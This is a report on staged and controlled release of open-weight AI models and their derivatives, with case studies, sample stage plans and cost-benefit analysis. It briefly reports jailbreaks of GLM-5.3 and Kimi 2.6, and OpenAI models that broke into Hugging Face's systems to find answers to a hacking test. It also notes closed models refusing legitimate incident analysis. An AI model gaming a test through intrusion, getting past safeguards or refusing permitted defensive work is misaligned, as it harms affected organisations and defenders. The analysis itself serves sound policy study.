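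Nobody can log the requests sent to downloaded derivatives, so researchers have little to rely on except the two methods that NIST's participants asked about, which are studying how people use the models and learning from incidents. If an incident report identified the exact model, and included the hash of its weights when investigators could recover the file, a hub could find the other copies it hosts and the upstream developer could see which change caused the problem.

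## Releasing a derivative model in stages

Staged release widens access to a model in steps, with a check before each one. Developers cannot take back published weights, so the aim is to learn as much as possible while they can still withdraw access.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. As access widens, more outsiders can study the model, but its developer has less control over misuse. Solaiman's fully open level includes the training data and code, which most open-weight developers do not release. The steps below follow the same order but also divide hosted access and downloads according to who is allowed to use them.

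### The steps of access

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Test scores, worst-case results, obvious faults | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted testers | Chosen outsiders, usually on the developer's servers | What specialists can do with the model, and how they get past its filters | Access, but not what the testers have learned |
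| Limited hosted access | A few hundred customers | How well monitoring works on real use | Access, with little disruption |
| General hosted access | Anyone with an account | Rare kinds of misuse, new jailbreaks | Access, with much more disruption |
| Approved download | Named people or organisations | What others find by fine-tuning the model and studying its weights | Very little, because nobody can confirm that a recipient deleted every copy |
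| Open weights | Anyone | Only what people publish or investigators find | Nothing |

Closing a customer's account does not fully reverse hosted access, because the customer can still use answers they have already collected to train another model. In the early stages, a developer should limit how much each account can generate and look for customers who seem to be collecting answers in bulk.

The number of users in an early stage limits what a developer can learn about rare misuse. If the developer finds no misuse among n users, it can be 95% confident that the true share of users who misuse the model is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 users and 0.1% for 3,000. If 100,000 people then downloaded the weights, a share of 0.1% would still mean 100 people misusing them. The formula assumes that monitoring catches every case and that early users resemble later ones. If monitoring catches only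 half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive text in bulk, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

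OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, making each version available to everyone at the same time. Two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy in August, so the public had a model of that size only about six months into OpenAI's nine-month schedule.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the closest real case to a staged derivative. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. But Z.ai made both models, so it didn't have the difficulty a downstream developer would have in finding out how the original worked.

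Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them also grew, and faster than the company expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on well-defended software, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for the open model Kimi K3, and 78.0% for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5. These are Z.ai's own results, but they gave the company a good reason to hesitate to release the model, since it was far ahead of the open models that attackers already had.

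Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that only those partners got the most sensitive exploit features. It also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights.

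Paying customers could also use GLM-5.3 from launch, through the API or subscriptions that started at $18 a month. In effect, Z.ai ran vetted testing with security partners alongside general hosted access, and gave the two groups different features. While the full model's weights were still pending, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, which people had already been using under the name Ox Alpha. A company that delays a model because of its hacking ability should test that model's relatives separately before releasing them.

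The full weights came out after about two weeks, as promised. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, the licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue is above a set level. The requirement gives Z.ai some influence over large hosts, but it doesn't apply to people who run the model privately.

Two important outside assessments arrived too late to affect the release. CAISI, the US testing centre, published one on 17 September. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could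 do, though it could also help defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so readers might want independent confirmation. Even so, a longer delay would have let Z.ai see results like these while it could still act on them.

Two weeks was also a short time for defenders to prepare. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Anthropic gave defenders more time with Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to trusted organisations. Anthropic said these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

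### Thinking Machines and the Inkling models

Thinking Machines Lab has published the clearest policy on staging open weights. It released the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The lab released the Inkling-Small weights on 30 July, according to its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).

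Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published the next day, explains the decisions. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. None of this suggested that the models were more dangerous than open models people could already download. As described, the fine-tuning was a milder test than OpenAI's for gpt-oss, because it removed refusals without training the models to be better at biology or hacking. That was probably enough for models some way behind the frontier.

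For more capable models, the company proposes opening access gradually, with a different purpose for each kind of access:

- Defenders use the hosted model early, so that they can find weaknesses and repair their systems.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build protective tools. The winners of a US government contest in automated security, for example, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
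- Vetted safety researchers study its internals.
- The public uses it under monitoring, so that the company can see patterns of misuse before the controls come off.

Hosted fine-tuning is the unusual step. Thinking Machines concedes that it allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access, but considers it less risky than releasing open weights. It also helps the company prepare for open release, because the company can see what customers try to turn the model into. The company has a commercial interest in this step because it sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service.

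According to the policy, stages should depend on evidence and needn't end in open weights. But it doesn't specify what evidence would justify the next stage, what should pause the rollout, or how to measure whether society is ready. The company says it will publish stop conditions later. Until it does, an outsider can't tell whether a particular release followed the policy.

The first model released under the policy was Inkling 2 Small, on 5 November 2026. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says that customers could use and fine-tune the model on Tinker, but couldn't download their fine-tuned versions until the company released the weights. Tinker ordinarily allows such downloads, so this restriction closed a loophole. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing was complete. Some outsiders had used the model before the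 official first stage, because the company had tried out early versions on a coding platform under the name Fledge-Alpha.

The model's weights are probably available now. Thinking Machines' product page, *Inkling*, lists the model under the heading "Open weights, ready to tinker", but that heading covers the whole Inkling family and the page gives no release date. Finding the files on Hugging Face would confirm the release.

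### Whether anyone has staged a derivative

These were all releases by original developers. There seems to be no published case of a downstream developer taking a comparable derivative through every stage from internal use to open weights, with a check at each one. Inkling is partly a derivative, because Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models late in its training, but the company controlled the base weights and the release.

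The French company Mistral released a derivative model in stages by accident. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch said Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The leak made the model available to everyone else soon after.

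Without examples, nobody knows how well staging works when the modifier has little money and no control over the base model. The same steps should still apply. A small company can host a model for 300 customers, but it may struggle to attract good testers or keep enough people watching for misuse.

### A sample plan

The illustrative plan below uses invented numbers and the fictional security model that scored 58 on a hacking test without its company's filters. Suppose worst-case testing produced a score of 63, and the company has decided not to publish the weights if anyone can push the score above 68.

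| Stage | Length | Users | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 2 weeks | 30 staff | Results for the derivative and its base model, the worst-case score, a rehearsed shutdown |
| Vetted testers | 4 weeks | 12 organisations, half defenders and half hired attackers | Ways past the filters, and how long each took to find |
| Limited hosted access | 4 weeks | 300 customers | False alarms, staff posing as attackers whom monitoring caught or missed, real misuse |
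| General hosted access | 8 weeks | At least 3,000 customers | The same figures, new jailbreaks, bulk collection of answers |
| Approved download | 4 weeks | 10 research groups | The highest hacking score after fine-tuning, and a record of every copy |
| Open weights | No end | Anyone | Incident reports, and popular derivatives on hubs |

At the end of each stage, a named approver decides what happens next.

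| Stage | Move on if | Hold if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The worst-case score is 68 or less | The score was still rising when testing ended | The score is above 68 |
| Vetted testers | Nobody gets past the filters in under 20 hours of work | Somebody does, until the company fixes the gap and retests | A tester carries out an attack that crosses a red line |
| Limited hosted access | Monitoring catches 90% of the staff posing as attackers and flags under 2% of honest customers | Monitoring misses either target | A customer uses the model in a serious attack |
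| General hosted access | The same targets hold, with no serious misuse | A new jailbreak works, or alarms rise without explanation | A customer uses the model in a serious attack |
| Approved download | No group scores above 63 | A group scores 64 to 68 | A group scores above 68, or the weights leak |

Holding means staying at the same stage until somebody has dealt with the problem. The company also holds when evidence is missing, because otherwise it could move on by failing to collect it. Stopping means suspending the release and reviewing it again from the beginning. That review may conclude that the model should stay hosted permanently.

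If research groups find a score of 66, the company's own worst-case test was too weak. Although 66 is below the limit, the company should find out what the researchers did differently and how much higher their method could raise the score. The plan therefore holds at 64.

The stages before open weights take 22 weeks, compared with the two weeks Z.ai took, and a better open model may well appear before the plan is finished. If one does, the company could consider shortening the remaining stages, but it should keep the limit of 68. It could also save time by running vetted testing alongside limited hosted access. Shortening general hosted access would be a worse choice, because rare misuse takes many users and some time to appear.

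For a compressed copy of a popular open model, a few days of internal testing would usually do instead.

### How staging fails

The simplest failure is to set no condition that would stop the release, which makes each stage just a waiting period. Z.ai and Thinking Machines both announced an expected release time before testing had finished. They may have been willing to miss it, but a public date puts pressure on the people who have to report bad results. *Beyond the Binary* criticizes how often people treat openness as a goal in itself, and a company that does so will tend to assume that every plan ends with open weights. A better announcement would give the conditions for release and leave out the date.

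Testers can also differ too much from real attackers. Vetted security firms follow contracts, work for a few days or weeks, and usually stop when they have enough for a report. A criminal can keep trying for months and combine the model with other models. Testers on a hosted service may also be unable to change the weights, which is the first thing many attackers would do after an open release. Simple attacks on GLM-5.3 still succeeded after two weeks of hardening, which suggests that the partners missed some weaknesses or that Z.ai decided to accept them. To make testing more realistic, half the vetted testers in the sample plan are hired attackers, who should be free to fine-tune the model on the company's machines.

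Leaks are most likely once outsiders hold the weights. Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that in future some weights might be accessible only to verified users. Verification helps, but the risk grows with every recipient. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% for ten recipients and 87% for 200.

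A developer can put a different hidden mark in each copy, which gives it some chance of tracing a leak. It can also let researchers examine the weights on its own servers, which gives them most of what they need without giving them a copy. If it allows downloads, it should make that decision knowing that the weights could become public the next day. In the sample plan, this means completing the red-line analysis before approved download rather than in the final stage.

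Staged release can also lead to favouritism, because the developer normally chooses the early testers and may prefer customers, investors' companies or researchers who have been friendly in the past. Those chosen can protect their systems and build products before their competitors. Testers who hope for another invitation may also soften their criticism. The developer can easily overlook small hospitals and volunteer software projects, which would benefit most from early warning.

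A 2021 proposal would have a neutral staged release board choose early testers. The board could publish its criteria, reserve places for critics and small organisations, and make it harder for a developer to drop a tester who reported something embarrassing. It would need technical staff, funding from outside the developers it dealt with, and the ability to decide within days. It would also have to keep the list of testers secret, since thieves could use it to pick targets. One board couldn't handle every derivative model, but it might manage the few close to the frontier. A company without access to a board could at least have someone outside its sales team choose the testers, and publish how they were chosen.

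The hardest problem in staging a derivative's release is that the base model may already be openly available. In that case, staging restricts access only to what the modifier added, and only until other people can easily add it themselves. If the derivative's only new feature is that it doesn't refuse harmful requests, staging achieves almost nothing, because anyone can download the base model and remove its refusals the same day.

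GLM-5.2 was already available under a permissive licence when Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. The delay still made some sense because Z.ai had trained the new model in so many simulated working environments that it used AI agents to help build them, and an outsider couldn't reproduce that in two weeks. A delay achieves much less when the improvement took only a public dataset and an afternoon of computing. Before planning any stages, the maker of a derivative should estimate how much time, money and private data a stranger would need to repeat the change. If a stranger could do it in a weekend for $200, a five-month plan is mostly wasted effort. The maker should also keep the training data and recipe private for as long as it withholds the weights, since publishing them would help others reproduce the model before its release.

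## What controlled release costs compared with open release

The sample plan in the last section keeps a security model's weights private for at least 22 weeks. Attackers can't download them during that time, but neither can hospitals, researchers or anyone else with a good use for them. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and what those people lose.

### What people gain from open weights

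Outsiders who have the weights can check a developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Safety researchers depend on this access. Dombrowski's team, for example, couldn't have stripped the refusals from Llama and Qwen through a chat window. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work internally also needs the weights. But older models are often good enough for this work. Gloaguen's team ran its 2025 watermark tests on Llama 2, released in 2023, so holding back one new derivative for a few months would do little to hinder such researchers.

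People can run open models on their own machines, so a clinic can use one without sending patient records out of the building. The provider also can't take away a downloaded copy. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access until the government lifted its restrictions.

Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages and trades that large providers neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open weights as critical for people in poorer regions to take part in AI development. The evidence is mostly individual projects, such as Meditron in medicine. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, cites GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, up 98% in a year, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The count indicates interest but doesn't measure how many projects were useful.

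The evidence on competition is better. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace where the balance between open and closed models shifts with relative price and ability, which suggests that they compete for the same customers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models in August 2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to shop around, but its figures also leave out everyone who runs a model privately. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, though openness may not explain the whole gap because Chinese developers also receive state support.

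Nobody has reliably estimated the total benefit of open release. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models add to the economy, so they used an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. Software is too different from model weights for that number to help with a release decision.

### How Hugging Face used an open model under attack

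The best-documented benefit to defenders was at Hugging Face. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze logs containing real attack commands with leading closed models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The stolen credentials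 in the logs also never left the company.

OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own closed models, which had broken in to look for answers to a test of their hacking ability. It was running the test with reduced safeguards. So the incident doesn't show that open weights are dangerous, or that publishing more of them would have prevented the attack.

Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can hinder a defender at a critical moment. How often this happens is unknown. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that nobody ran the same analysis on matched models or measured how long an override would have taken. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own machines.

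Release controls could have made this harder. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only in June. If Z.ai had followed a 22-week plan, Hugging Face would have needed to be an approved recipient or to use an older open model. The older model might have been good enough, since reading logs is easier than breaking into a network, but nobody has tested this.

### What the controls cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback, because a derivative held back for 22 weeks may be out of date when it is released. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something equally good elsewhere. A state agency may be able to steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have no alternative.

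Commey models this with a rate, λ, at which each group finds a substitute. The chance that a member still has none after t years is e^(−λt). In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year without a release, about 61% of the skilled attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders, so withholding the model would delay the defenders more. But casual attackers have hardly any substitutes, so a release gives them nearly the whole benefit of the model, which can outweigh the gain to defenders.

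Compliance burdens small developers most because much of its cost is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost a hypothetical $300,000, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it on compliance, while a company with $1 million would spend 30%. Some small companies would stop making capable derivatives, leaving more of the market to large firms.

In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. He has also said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That's true, but many of those industries consist of companies large enough to employ compliance staff, and many makers of derivative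 models are individuals.

Controls can also push users towards models that have none. Sacks cited a developer who said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. That is one person's account, but Hugging Face did much the same thing. Competitors can also undermine a developer's caution. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 for more safety tests, and CFG reports that within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests. If a delay mainly sends users to a careless developer, it may leave everyone slightly less safe.

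### What open release costs

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are published. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk. It is also the best argument for waiting, because waiting too long loses some months of benefit, while publishing too early is a mistake the developer can't correct.

The loss of control matters most when somebody finds a serious flaw. In 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, spent a week getting past the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. According to CBS News, the model then produced instructions for making bombs and nerve agents, and wrote instructions for a second AI agent with even fewer restrictions. Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem but had not received a reply. Moonshot could patch its hosted service, but it couldn't repair or withdraw the copies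 people had already downloaded.

CBS News also describes how Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned the accounts and reported them. Anthropic could do this because it had kept control of the model. Nobody could have noticed the same conduct on a private copy of an open model.

A weakness in a popular base model may also spread to thousands of models built on it, and each maker then has to decide whether to adopt a fix. Casper and colleagues observe that companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open weights, presumably because other people bear most of the harm.

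### The July letter and Amodei's response

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models, and reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging the US government not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 77 signatories when Amodei replied three days later, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

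The signatory companies' strongest argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and adapt. If everyone depends on a few closed models, a single breach or hidden fault could affect everyone. The companies accept that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban and want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms".

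Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wants compulsory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

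Amodei's example is a good but narrow reply to the letter. Hugging Face's experience supports the companies on hacking, because a defender with a good model can find and fix software flaws. Nobody can protect people against a new virus nearly as fast, so a developer should decide separately for each risk area. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a poor rule, because released weights can't be recalled and the first demonstrated harm may be catastrophic.

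The companies could reply that the same tests would be harder for open models to pass, because they have to pass without a provider's filters and monitoring. A neutral rule could therefore still keep most of the strongest models closed. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, including in China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible, but if that cooperation fails, the rule would mainly delay developers in countries that enforce it.

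Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips and cloud computing to companies that run open ones. In Commey's analysis, a lab can favour more restriction than society needs because restriction protects its subscription revenue, and a company can favour too much openness because openness undercuts a competitor while the harm from misuse falls on others.

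The two positions are closer than the argument suggested. The letter and Amodei both oppose prohibition. The letter also opposes "premature restrictions", but its signatories support rigorous evaluation. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. They disagree mainly about whether a developer should have to pass a test before publishing a sufficiently dangerous model.

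### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They looked closely at Cursor's maker and two other firms. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families.

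The chairmen found that the companies had ordinary commercial reasons for using Chinese models, which are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report, the chairmen compare the spread of downloadable models with the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that finding every derivative of a model is much harder than finding a radio on a mast, because a company can download the model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. This is their strongest argument, and it fits Xu and colleagues' finding that outsiders often can't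 trace the terms of a model even one step from its parent.

They also warn that attackers can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars in computing. They cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The breaches count fully against open weights only if the attacker ran the model privately, since DeepSeek also sells hosted access.

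The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists a product's AI components (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

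Uren likes the idea of an American programme but finds the report vague about the danger. The chairmen warn of security problems that ordinary tests may miss, but any AI system could have such problems. DoorDash told them that it already treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks the files against cryptographic hashes. Amodei had also objected in July that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so stopping those businesses from using Chinese models doesn't stop attackers.

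The report is therefore mainly about dependence on China, and it favors more open models if Americans make them. It gives little reason to keep derivatives closed, but it does give a reason to keep good records. Under these proposals, a company selling a model built on Qwen could lose federal customers. Cursor has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

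### When a delay pays for itself

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose a derivative model would bring 1 unit of benefit a month, and its maker is considering a two-month delay for more testing. The model may have a fault that would cause a loss of 50 units if not caught before release.

The delay costs 2 units. If p is the chance that it catches the fault and so prevents the loss, it saves 50p on average. The delay pays if

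50p > 2, or p > 4%.

The threshold changes a great deal with the size of the loss and the value of the model.

| Benefit lost per month | Possible loss of 10 | Possible loss of 50 | Possible loss of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 units | 60% | 12% | 1.2% |

Almost any delay is worthwhile if the main concern is epidemics (right-hand column), but few delays are if the main concern is phishing emails (left-hand column).

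p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, the extra testing finds it, and the maker acts on the result. If the chance of a fault is 20%, testing finds half of such faults, and the maker always acts on the result, p is 10% and the delay is easily worthwhile. But if attackers could cause two thirds of the loss anyway with another model, the delay could prevent only about 17 units of loss. The threshold for p would then rise to 12%, and the delay would no longer be worthwhile.

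The simple version also assumes that the maker can fix the fault and then release the model. If the maker has to cancel the release and lose another 20 units of benefit, the delay is worthwhile only if 50p > 2 + 20p, so the threshold is 6.7%.

Each further month of delay has to be justified separately. A third month costs another unit, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catching the fault by at least 2 percentage points. Testers usually find the easy problems first, which is a reason to end a delay when they are finding few new ones.

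### Inputs nobody can estimate well

The monthly benefit is the easiest input to guess, since a maker can look at sales or downloads of similar models. The chance of a serious fault and the size of the loss are much harder to guess, because nobody has a long record of comparable releases. In the right-hand column of the table, the decision could depend on whether the chance of a serious fault is 0.3% or 0.5%, and no existing test is precise enough to distinguish the two.

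Commey lists six quantities that a fuller calculation needs and that nobody has measured:

- how quickly skilled attackers could get an equally good model some other way
- how quickly and cheaply defenders could do the same
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many people would attack only because the release made it easy, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection wider access produces, and how the costs of attack and defence compare
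- how often hosted safeguards block legitimate defensive work, and how long an override takes

Commey compared four release policies in a model, using 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, and in 32.3% with wider ones. If a calculation seems to settle which policy is best in general, its assumptions probably determined the answer.

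### Compromise proposals

Most serious proposals fall between a ban and unconditional release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues, dated July 2025 but released as a paper in February 2026) proposes tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but would still be valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, and they would apply for access much as they do for medical data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed environment, without receiving the weights. The most capable models might never become open.

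The scheme keeps most of the benefits to research at much lower risk, but it does less for small companies that want to build products and for defenders without academic posts. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government safety institutes and outside experts, who have not yet agreed on them.

Commey's defender-first policy gives chosen defenders the model early and then publishes it. The early access helps only if they install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

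μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the head start in years. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. A two-month head start then succeeds only 32% of the time. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, even an endless head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Commey therefore suggests tying the public release to milestones such as tested patches, which is better than choosing a date.

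For models that American rules can't delay, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release (CNAS, 2026).

| Proposal | Who gets the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | Everyone for most models, vetted researchers for the riskiest | No agreed thresholds, and any recipient could leak the weights |
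| Amodei's compulsory tests | Everyone, if the model passes | Needs cooperation from other countries, including China |
| Commey's defender-first window | Chosen defenders, then everyone | Fails if defenders are slow or attackers have substitutes |
| CNAS's rapid assessments | Everyone, straight away | Comes too late to stop a release |

None of these would have helped Hugging Face quickly unless it already had access to a suitable model. Commey suggests two remedies for such emergencies. An organisation that runs critical systems could keep a vetted model on its own servers, and the developer wouldn't need to publish that model. Or a provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode that refuses fewer requests. Its use would be recorded in logs that nobody can secretly alter, and reviewed afterwards.

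Makers of derivatives would find the tiers hardest to run, because someone who fine-tunes models alone can't check hundreds of researchers' credentials. A model hub could check credentials for all these makers. It could also keep the lowest tier free of paperwork for the great majority of derivatives, which add no serious risk.
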